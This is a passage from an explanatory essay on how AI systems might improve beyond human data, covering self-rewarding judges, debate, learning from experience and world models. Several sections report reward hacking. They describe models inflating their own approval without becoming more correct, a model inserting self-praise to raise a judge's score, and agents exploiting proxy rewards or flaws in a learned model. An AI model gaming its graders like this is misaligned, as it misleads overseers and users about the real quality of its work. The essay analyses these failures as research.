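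For longer or more specialised work, developers can give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to subjects without verifiable answers. A person or model writes the criteria and gives each a weight, the judge decides which ones the answer meets, and

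reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

A rubric for a research plan might give three points for a test that could refute the hypothesis, two for a control group and one for a realistic budget. A plan that lacked only the control group would score 4/6, or 0.67. Checking each criterion is easier than judging the whole plan, and people can inspect the criteria. But a plan can meet every criterion and still be pointless if the rubric has no criterion for whether the research is worth doing.

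In self-rewarding, the model being trained is also the judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of five. Training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers made the model more likely to write the higher-scoring one. The improved model then wrote and scored the next batch. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9 to 15.4 to 20.4 per cent over three versions of the model.

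### Why a judge might train a model better than itself

Yuan and colleagues argue that superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback, which people cannot supply. The hope is that judging is easier than doing, so a model can recognise answers that are slightly better than those it usually writes. Training the model on its own verdicts would then improve its answers. If this also makes it a better judge, developers can repeat the process.

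A mediocre judge could train an excellent model, even if the judge itself never improves. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, and its judge approves 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, so the judge's verdicts on these answers are correct 80 per cent of the time. If training makes the model produce only the kinds of answer the judge approves, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.9/0.3, or three. The model is then right 75 per cent of the time after one round, 90 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three.

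This works only if the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the questions. Suppose instead that on a fifth of the questions the judge favours wrong answers, approving 90 per cent of them and only 30 per cent of right ones. On those questions, the same three rounds reduce the model's accuracy from 50 per cent to under 4. Its overall accuracy reaches 78 per cent and can never pass 80 unless the judge improves on those questions.

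Yuan and colleagues found that their model became a better judge as it trained, although they expected the effect to level off. Its answers did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, which they took as a sign that the method mainly helped the model use what it already knew. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a related loop, but the reward in its analysis is the probability the model already assigns to an answer. The analysis therefore explains how a model can become more consistent, but not how it can correct a false belief.

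Another approach is to train the judge too. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also rates its own judgments. This may correct careless grading, but because the same model rates the judgments, it can miss the same errors it missed when making them.

### Errors that judge and student share

When a model and its judge share the same errors, training can quickly raise the judge's approval without making the answers more correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters judged its own answers to 1,319 school-level mathematics problems and trained on the verdicts. The share of answers it approved rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 per cent. A model from the same family with 3.5 times as many parameters also accepted 77 per cent of the wrong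 answers, and the share that Google's Gemma accepted rose from 76 to 92 per cent. The effect was weaker for a version of Llama that had judged its own work more strictly from the start.

Using the same parameters for answering and judging makes the problem worse. A model can earn more reward by writing better answers or by grading more generously, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that ordinary training does not favor the first. In that paper, a model trained this way without safeguards lost about 19 points on an instruction-following test in 400 steps. According to *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026), learning to answer better also improves the judge as long as both tasks push the shared parameters in compatible directions. Once bad verdicts disrupt this, a round of training can damage the judge, which then gives worse verdicts in the next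 round.

Early results can therefore be misleading. In one popular method, a model answers a question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that this method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. But in larger training runs, every reward that models generated from their own outputs eventually led to collapse, usually within about 1,000 steps. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent in 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Another study in the review found that three models lost 21.6 per cent of the problems they could solve and gained only 0.7 per cent, although their single-attempt scores held steady or improved. This roughly matches the calculation above for a judge with fixed blind spots.

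A model can also game a separate judge. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model trained to predict how software will respond can learn to raise its score by inserting praise for itself into its predictions, without making them more accurate. Its developers based part of the reward on fixed rules that self-praise could not affect. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's impression, but heavy use of AI judges would produce this kind of fault.

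*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites work by Lin in which models trained on coding problems improved and then collapsed even though a program checked every answer, so a faulty judge does not explain every collapse. The survey leaves open whether training the judge removes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere. I think the evidence favours the second answer for judges that never receive outside information. Even a small supply of checked answers or experimental results helps, because it can reveal which questions the judge gets backwards.

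### Whether judging research is easier than doing it

AI judges have done well at comparing summaries, everyday advice and responses to harmful requests, all of which ordinary people can also judge. Research may be harder to judge. Although checking a finished proof is easier than finding it, judging a research proposal means predicting what will happen when somebody carries it out, which may be as hard as doing the work.

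*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judges on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the test's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher had given scores at least two points apart and was confident in both. Other researchers favoured the same proposal an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, and the rest did no better than guessing. Fable 5 scored only 48 per cent when it reasoned briefly.

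The detailed results are less encouraging for this route than the overall score. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, which implies that it got most of the other 18 wrong. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, which is the comparison a training loop usually needs. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on these same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the bias looks like a natural result of training models to follow instructions.

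Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, scores are uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of models means little. The human standard is also questionable. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may be too little to form a considered opinion.

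Other tests found a similar weakness. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), the best AI judge's rankings of research proposals had a correlation of 0.42 with a human panel's, compared with 0.57 for individual human reviewers. *rTaste* (2026) had AI agents read a recent paper and each propose five small follow-up experiments, and found no evidence that the experiment an agent chose as its best was better than the first one it had written. If a model can't pick out the best of its own ideas, the self-rewarding loop has no useful signal to train on.

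Training can improve AI judges. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes judges trained on scientists' preferences, which predicted those preferences 62 to 69 per cent of the time, while people agreed with each other 61 per cent of the time. This suggests that scientific taste can be learned, but the judges' ability still comes from human ratings, as in Cotra's baseline.

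Models do much better when they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate agent ran them and reported back. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. In a 2026 study from Anthropic, AI agents found better ways to reduce ten measurable faults in language models than 28 experienced researchers did. In both studies, measurements showed which ideas worked, so the systems did not need to judge a proposal from its text alone.

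### Debate and amplification

Two older proposals try to keep a weak judge useful by breaking hard questions into easy ones. In iterated amplification, a person or model splits a question into parts, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the answers. This is slow, but the result should be better than a single copy could produce. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, use copies of it in the next round, and repeat.

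In debate, two models defend opposite answers. Each attacks the weakest claim in the other's case, and the other defends that claim with smaller ones. The dispute narrows until the judge can settle it, and the winner gets the reward. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and this continues for six levels, the full argument has a million claims at the lowest level, but the judge has to check only one. This works if an honest debater can always find the false claim.

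Cotra raised two doubts in the *Appendices* to her essay. First, the smallest claims have to be as simple as whether ice floats in water, and she was not sure that a question like whether an action is honest and harmless can be reduced to claims that simple. Nobody had shown that it could. Second, the only systematic experiment on debate she knew of, with human debaters, found that the dishonest side often had a winning strategy. One such strategy would be to make an argument so tangled that the opponent knows it is wrong but cannot find the mistake.

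Later results with language models were more encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. But the answer to such a question is in the story, and a debater can quote it, whereas the value of a research programme may depend on many weak considerations. The discussions in *TASTE* are a small warning. Agreement across all the researchers' preferences fell from 53 per cent before they talked to 49 per cent afterwards, and it rose only among the preferences they held with strong confidence.

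Cotra's other doubt was that debate might take too much computing. A model may learn something much more easily than it can explain it to a weaker judge, as an experienced doctor may recognise an illness long before being able to justify the diagnosis. Debate would then use a lot of computing to teach what simpler training teaches with much less, and she expected developers to feel pressure to cut corners and go back to something like HFDT. In mathematics and programming, developers can also check answers with a program. To justify the extra computing, debate and amplification would have to help with questions that neither people nor programs can judge directly, which are also the questions where researchers find it hardest to tell whether the methods work.

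## Learning from experience without human data

Trying an idea and measuring what happens can show whether it works, even when neither people nor programs can judge it in advance. In this route, an agent acts, observes the results and adjusts its behaviour to get better ones. It keeps learning for as long as it runs, with little or no help from human text, demonstrations or ratings, so most of its ability has to come from experience. Training on machine-checked rewards also uses trial and error, but there a pretrained model practises on prepared tasks and usually stops learning before anyone uses it.

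### Silver and Sutton's argument

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the best-known case for this route. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning.

Their first premise is that useful human data are running out. They write that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality sources that could still improve a strong agent, and that progress from human data alone is slowing. They do not quantify the slowdown, and the estimates of the stock of text discussed earlier leave room for further gains.

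Silver and Sutton's second premise is that human data would limit an agent even if the supply were endless, because the data doesn't yet contain new theorems and technologies. Ratings have a similar limit when an expert judges a plan before anyone tries it, because the agent gets no reward for a good strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on the reasoning of people 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. They argue that an agent would have to run experiments to move beyond such ideas, as people did.

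Silver and Sutton argue that an agent can always generate more experience, and that this experience becomes more useful as the agent improves. By contrast, they say, a strong agent would soon outgrow any fixed procedure for producing synthetic data.

The last premise of "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is that rewards can come from measured results, which the paper calls grounded rewards. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and an agent designing materials could learn from their tensile strength. People can also provide grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and saying how it tasted. An expert's rating of the recipe isn't grounded, because it only predicts the result.

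Silver and Sutton conclude that agents learning in this way will exceed human ability in many fields and greatly speed up science. They think today's technology is a sufficient foundation, given the right algorithms. But their argument also requires that an agent can learn enough from the experience it can practically gather, which is much less certain. Human data may also be the best starting point, even if they are not enough on their own. The evidence for leaving them out altogether comes mainly from board games, and AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's example of the new era, began with human proofs.

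### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The first AlphaGo began by imitating people. DeepMind trained a network on about 30 million positions from strong players' online games until it could predict the next move 57 per cent of the time, then improved it through games against versions of itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It knew the rules and started by playing at random. Its network takes a board position and produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, a search program explores about 1,600 continuations, favouring moves that the network considers likely or that have led to promising positions. The share of the search that goes to each move, π, is usually a better guide than the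 network's first guess. The program chooses its move from these shares, plays the game to the end and records the result z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

where the sum covers all the possible moves, plus a small penalty for large parameters. The first term moves v towards the actual result, and the second moves p towards π.

The network might give a move a probability of 10 per cent, while the search finds that the move leads to good positions and uses 40 per cent of its effort there. Training then raises the network's probability for that move towards 40 per cent, so the next search starts from a better guess and can look further ahead. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because a player facing its equal wins about half its games.

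After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Dropping human games accounts for only part of this margin, because DeepMind had also improved the network and the search. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, since it used much the same method but started from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11 after 40 days of training. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games alone. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. In Go, human games gave a program a head start but were not necessary for reaching the highest level.

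AlphaZero applied the same approach to chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and later won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest in a match of 1,000. The four-hour figure understates the computation involved, because about 5,000 of Google's AI chips were generating games in parallel, which would have taken one chip more than two years.

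### What board games have that the world lacks

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing agents never progressed from simulations to open-ended problems. Several features of board games make learning from experience unusually easy.

The rules of a board game are exact, so a search program knows what position follows each move. Sutton made this point in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and added that Lean does the same for mathematics. In most other fields, the agent has to learn a model of how the world responds before it can plan. DeepMind's MuZero learned such a model and planned with it in board games and Atari video games, so Sutton's claim that no existing system does this is too strong. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and business partner, made the narrower claim in the same interview that no system does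 it using abstractions it has discovered for itself.

Board games also take little compute to simulate. A program can play millions of them and lose most without harming anybody. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been a week-long laboratory experiment, a thousand laboratories working in parallel would have needed about 94 years.

Every game of Go has a winner, even when both players choose their moves at random, so learning can start with the first game. Most useful work gives a beginner no such signal, a problem known as sparse reward. If a task takes 20 steps, each with ten options, and only one sequence works, an agent acting at random will succeed on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. Developers can reward partial progress, and Silver and Sutton point to older methods that reward an agent for exploring what it finds surprising. But the usual solution is to start from a pretrained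 model, and an agent without one would need another source of early successes.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed give another reason for agents to learn from experience, and to never stop learning. Their big world hypothesis is that in many decision-making problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Such an agent cannot represent the best policy for every situation, according to a summary of a talk by Javed from the research institute Amii (2023). Sutton and Javed argue that more computing power does not solve this, because the world becomes more complex as computers improve. They add that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex agents cannot fully model each other.

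A small agent can still do well by learning about whichever part of the world it is in. For example, suppose a weather forecaster can store only one number, and the temperature is 0 degrees all winter and 20 all summer. If it always forecasts 10 degrees, it is off by 10 degrees every day. It would be wrong on only two days a year if it replaced its number each day with the latest temperature.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, who think that a single process generates reality and that large models will approximate it increasingly well. If so, an agent trained in a good enough simulator could work in the real world immediately. Both ideas may be partly right. A large model could capture general laws of physics or economics and still have to learn what a particular customer wants or how a particular machine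 has worn down.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis mathematically. It treats the agent as a small program running inside its environment, much like a pattern of cells inside Conway's Game of Life, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent. The agent's goal, called interactivity, favours behaviour that keeps becoming more complex but remains predictable from the agent's past experience. In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. However, the goal rewards continual change, so the result is weak evidence about jobs that stay much the same. In the paper's experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting.

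The hypothesis leads Sutton and Javed to reject synthetic data as a substitute for experience. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation. Before anyone can generate good training data for it, an expert has to work out what good data would look like, so progress still depends on human expertise. Sutton adds that a simulated world will always be small and wrong in places. No program can generate accurate data about what another person is thinking, or about how friction will wear down a robot's motors.

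One of the interviewers replied that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators whenever they failed to match real roads, and that an agent should build and correct its own. That goal is reasonable, but his argument does not show that synthetic data are a mistake in general. AlphaZero learned entirely in simulation, which worked because the simulation was exact.

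### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Continual learning means that a system improves while it is in use and keeps those improvements. Just leaving training switched on can fail in two ways. In catastrophic forgetting, new training overwrites what the network already knew. In loss of plasticity, the network gradually gets worse at learning anything new.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, demonstrated the second problem. The researchers gave networks a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two of 1,000 categories of picture, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder on average, so falling scores would mean that the networks were learning less well. Early in the series, networks reached about 88 per cent accuracy, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple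 linear model, or worse. The preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reported a fall from 89 to 77 per cent.

In another test, a network learned to recognise 100 types of object, five at a time. Earlier learning helped at first, but by the end the network was 5 per cent less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100. The decline was worse in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million training steps and then got worse, even though nothing in its surroundings changed. After 20 million steps it failed every time, and most units in its network had become inactive.

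The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds to ordinary training by resetting a tiny fraction of the network's least useful units to random values at each step. The algorithm estimates a unit's usefulness from how much it contributes to the network's output. A reset unit starts with no influence on the output, so it does not disturb what the network already does, and it has some time to become useful before the algorithm can replace it. Resetting units restores some of the variety that a network has at the start of training. Continual backpropagation removed the loss of plasticity in the 100-object test and worked best in the other two tests.

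The abstract states that only methods which keep adding variety preserve plasticity indefinitely, but the experiments support a weaker claim. A standard technique that keeps parameters small also kept the picture network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. In the ant experiment, continual backpropagation needed a little of the same technique to work reliably. Dohare and colleagues used small networks because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. Their tests also measured how well networks learned new things, not how well they remembered old ones, and in the 100-object test the network kept training on the old objects.

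For forgetting, Sutton proposes giving each parameter its own step size, which controls how far one example can move it. Parameters that hold established knowledge would barely change, while others would adapt quickly. His 1992 algorithm IDBD, set out in *Learning to Forget* (2026), does this for a simple linear predictor. If δ is the prediction error, xᵢ an input, wᵢ its weight and αᵢ the weight's step size, the rules are

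βᵢ ← βᵢ + θδxᵢhᵢ, αᵢ = exp(βᵢ), wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢδxᵢ.

Here θ is a small constant and hᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight. The step size grows when the latest correction points the same way as the recent ones and shrinks when it points the other way. An input that is only noise produces corrections in random directions, so the algorithm gradually stops learning from it. Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm, but he has yet to show this in a network anywhere near the size of a modern language model.

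### Whether frozen models can become experts

Most language models have fixed parameters, or weights, after release. Sutton argues that a system with frozen weights cannot have the expertise of someone with a PhD, because it no longer learns. If this claim is about what such models can already do, it is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of 2026. It is more plausible if it means that they cannot become experts in something missing from their training data, such as a company's unwritten habits. Byrnes made a similar argument in the discussion of imitation.

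As with Byrnes's argument, one reply is that notes or a long context can substitute for updating the weights. Silver and Sutton's paper counts adaptation within the context as a form of learning. In the later interview, Javed accepts that context can change what a model does but says that some changes have to be made in the weights. He compares this to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. They can learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet, but a note saying that the sense had gone would not be enough, because they have to rebuild a skill that everything else depended on.

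Another reply is that developers already update the weights of models in use. The coding tool Cursor collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and periodically retrains the model on it. Javed accepts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, since one person cannot teach the model something without competing with everyone else's data. A company called Engram addresses this by training a separate model for each team, as its founders explain in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. It often uses adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Keeping those weights fixed limits how much new training can damage old knowledge, though it may also limit how much the model can learn.

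These methods weaken the argument that language models have to be replaced by a completely different kind of system. A developer could combine pretraining, notes, adapters and a new model every few months. Javed has no objection to pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards. But he doubts that developers can add his and Sutton's algorithms to existing models, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge. They would have to train a new model from the beginning.

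### How much experience an agent needs

Sample efficiency, or how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience, has improved greatly in Atari games. In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q network played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the human testers had about two hours of practice. By 2021 EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and plans with it, could beat the testers' score on the median game after two hours of play, less than 1/400 of the deep Q network's playing time.

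More complex games still take far more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 40 years would play 146,000, about a thirtieth of the number AlphaGo Zero played in three days. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had played for the equivalent of 45,000 years when it beat the world champions in 2019. These comparisons make the programs look a little less efficient at learning than they are, because people begin with knowledge from evolution and from the rest of their lives. But that is also a reason to give an agent prior knowledge, and human data are the easiest source of it to obtain.

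Learning efficiently is harder from a continuous stream of experience. Many successful systems store past experience and train on it repeatedly in shuffled order. An agent that discards each moment after using it once can't do this, and successive moments are so alike that its training can become unstable. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) describes both problems and methods that reduce them, including limits on how far one update can change the network.

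Even an efficient agent has to wait for results. Silver and Sutton accept that trials of a new drug can't be completed overnight, and they suggest that such delays may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. The delays are also a drawback of this route. Many copies of an agent could share their experience, but this doesn't help when each experiment depends on the last. Agents could also practise in a learned model of the world, as the next section describes.

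### Choosing what to reward

Many outcomes can be measured, but few are exactly what people want. An AI tutor rewarded for Spanish exam results could drill its pupil on likely questions without teaching much of the language. A health assistant rewarded for a low resting heart rate might recommend unnecessary medication. These are examples of reward hacking, which can happen even when rewards are based on real consequences.

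Silver and Sutton propose a reward with two levels. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The agent learns from that reward, while the user's reports of satisfaction gradually adjust how the network combines the measurements. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning. In their example, an agent making paperclips would have its reward changed by signs of human concern before it used up the Earth's resources. They admit that this does not guarantee the agent's goals will match what people want.

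The proposal is practical when mistakes are visible and reversible, as with a bad exercise plan. It works less well when a user cannot tell that something is wrong, or when the harm appears years later. It also makes human approval the final test, which brings back some of the weaknesses of ratings.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company registered in November 2025. The company says it aims to build a superintelligence that learns endlessly and discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In June 2026 it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it was valued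 at $5 billion and had given six new recruits the title of cofounder, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Kahn says it plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. The news about Ineffable has been about its staff, money and chips, and isn't evidence that those methods work outside games.

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies. They want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Javed says this is impossible with current hardware, since storing that many parameters would probably take more power, but he expects it to become feasible in five to ten years. Sutton supports this estimate by assuming that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives a tenfold improvement over five years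 and a hundredfold improvement over ten. Reaching 20 watts in ten years would therefore require that a 2,000-watt version be possible today.

In his NeurIPS talk *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton outlined a design for an agent that builds its own abstractions. The agent would notice a useful feature of its situation, such as an open door, and set itself the task of bringing that feature about. It would then learn a skill for the task and a model of what the skill does, and use such models to plan. This would let it plan a trip across a city without planning each leg movement. Every part of the agent would keep learning, and every weight would have its own step size.

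Oak Lab's first research post introduced NetworkIDBD, a version of IDBD for neural networks, according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). In the lab's tests, it learned the real pattern in a noisy stream of data, while the standard training method also fitted the noise. This supports one component of the design but is far from an agent that can do research. Sutton's research programme, the Alberta Plan of 2022, has 12 steps, and reliable continual learning in deep networks is only the second. Javed expects such systems to perform worse than existing ones at first, and gives this as a reason why large laboratories with products to sell will not build them.

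## Learning a model of the physical world

An agent that can predict the results of its actions can reject most of the bad ones without trying them. It would then need fewer slow and expensive real trials. The predictions come from a world model. It takes the current situation s and a possible action a, and predicts the next situation:

next s = f(s, a).

Researchers also use the term "world model" for models that predict how a scene will continue without taking actions as input. World models would be a separate route to transformative AI only if a system got most of its ability from learning to predict recordings of the world, especially video, and then used what it had learned to plan.

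### Three kinds of world model

Some world models generate video. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, turns a written description into a photorealistic scene that an agent can move through. The publication Transformer reports that agents can stay in these scenes for only a few minutes and can do little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, which makes a similar system, wrote that both systems show only "what a viewer would see, not what is". For example, a generated city can look perfect from above but become incoherent when somebody drives through it.

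Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses its world model to train an agent. It compresses each image into a short code, then learns to predict the next code and the reward from the current code and an action. The agent practises on short imagined sequences and returns to the real environment to collect fresh data for the model. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer was the first system to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without learning from human play. Collecting diamonds takes a long chain of steps. However, the agent can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, since a plan that works only because of a wrong prediction earns as much imagined reward as a good one.

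The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts an abstract summary of what will happen without producing an image. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from generative to predictive learning. The categories overlap. Dreamer also predicts compressed codes, but it learns them partly by reconstructing the original image.

### How JEPA works

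The largest published test of JEPA on video and robots is V-JEPA 2, a model that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. They cut each clip into small blocks and hid some of them. A network called the encoder, E, turned the visible part x into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise what is there. A second network, the predictor P, received these embeddings and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicted the embeddings of the hidden blocks. To supply the right answers, a copy of the encoder, E′, processed the whole clip y. Training reduced the difference

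|P(E(x)) − E′(y)|,

which counted only the hidden blocks.

The model predicts embeddings because much of what a camera records is unpredictable. In a video of a lawn, nobody can predict where each blade of grass will be in the next frame, yet a model that predicts pixels has to draw them all. Video generators pick one possible future, but they still have to fill in every detail. An encoder can leave the grass out of the embedding and keep the path of a ball rolling across it.

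However, the encoder could also leave out everything and give every video the same embedding. The prediction error would then be zero, but the embeddings would be useless. This failure is called collapse. To prevent it, Assran and colleagues did not train E′ directly, but set its parameters to a running average of E's earlier ones, so the encoder could not move the answers towards the predictions in a single step. This works in practice, although a constant output would still have zero error.

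A 2025 version, LeJEPA, removes that loophole with SIGReg, which penalizes embeddings that don't follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction across the whole dataset. Giving every input the same embedding leaves no spread, so it incurs a large penalty. In LeWorldModel, a small world model built this way, the change reduced the number of settings researchers had to tune from six or seven to about one, according to 鉅亨網's *楊立昆對了*.

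### Planning with a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 learned to fill in missing video, but it could not control a robot because it had no information about what particular actions would do. To build V-JEPA 2-AC (for "action-conditioned"), Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for the task or for whether the arm succeeded. The predictor took the current view, the arm's position and a proposed movement, and predicted the embedding of the view a quarter of a second later.

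To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result, which the encoder turns into an embedding g. The planner then looks for actions a that make

|P(a, current view) − g|

as small as possible. It tries 800 random actions, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, tries 800 more like them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The arm carries out the best action, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again. Each action takes about 16 seconds to choose.

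The researchers tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 model trained by imitation on over a million robot recordings and then on the same collection of recordings as V-JEPA 2-AC.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
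| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The researchers also trained Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, on the robot recordings and used it to plan actions. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidate actions as their own model, and it never completed a pick-and-place task.

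These are good results for a robot in an unfamiliar room after so little robot data. But people did much of the planning. For pick-and-place, they supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and then in place. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. Longer plans are harder because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. To do research, a planner would have to work out the intermediate steps itself, often for a goal that nobody could photograph in advance.

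### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion, according to Agenda Digitale's *World model su GPU*. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that the company wants to work with manufacturers and with biomedical and robotics companies, and eventually to build a "universal world model", but that LeCun has given no date for a first release.

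He argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. People and animals also learn new tasks from very little experience, and he says that prediction in an abstract space makes this possible. He concludes that language models will become more useful, especially for writing code, but will not reach human-level intelligence. This argument doesn't depend on his separate claim that a language model's errors multiply.

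LeCun supports the first premise with a calculation from his keynote at the ECCV 2026 computer-vision conference, which 雷峰网 published in an edited Chinese version as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. All public text comes to about 30 trillion tokens of two or three bytes each, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A child's two optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying about one byte per second. The Chinese version puts a four-year-old's waking time at 60,000 hours, which is longer than four years. With a more realistic 16,000 hours, the child has still received 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much data as a model could get from all public text.

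But bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while people write down mostly what they think is worth recording. People who have been blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and can still become scientists. Their case shows that the optic nerve figure greatly overstates what a mind needs, but not that text is enough, since they still have touch and movement. The calculation is better evidence that video is a huge supply of training data, which matters if text runs short.

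*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) found that as language models and vision models get larger, they increasingly match in which things they represent as similar. This would be surprising if text contained little about the visible world. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that later work by EPFL scientists gives a more nuanced picture. The leading language models now also train on images, so the premise applies only to models that learn from text alone.

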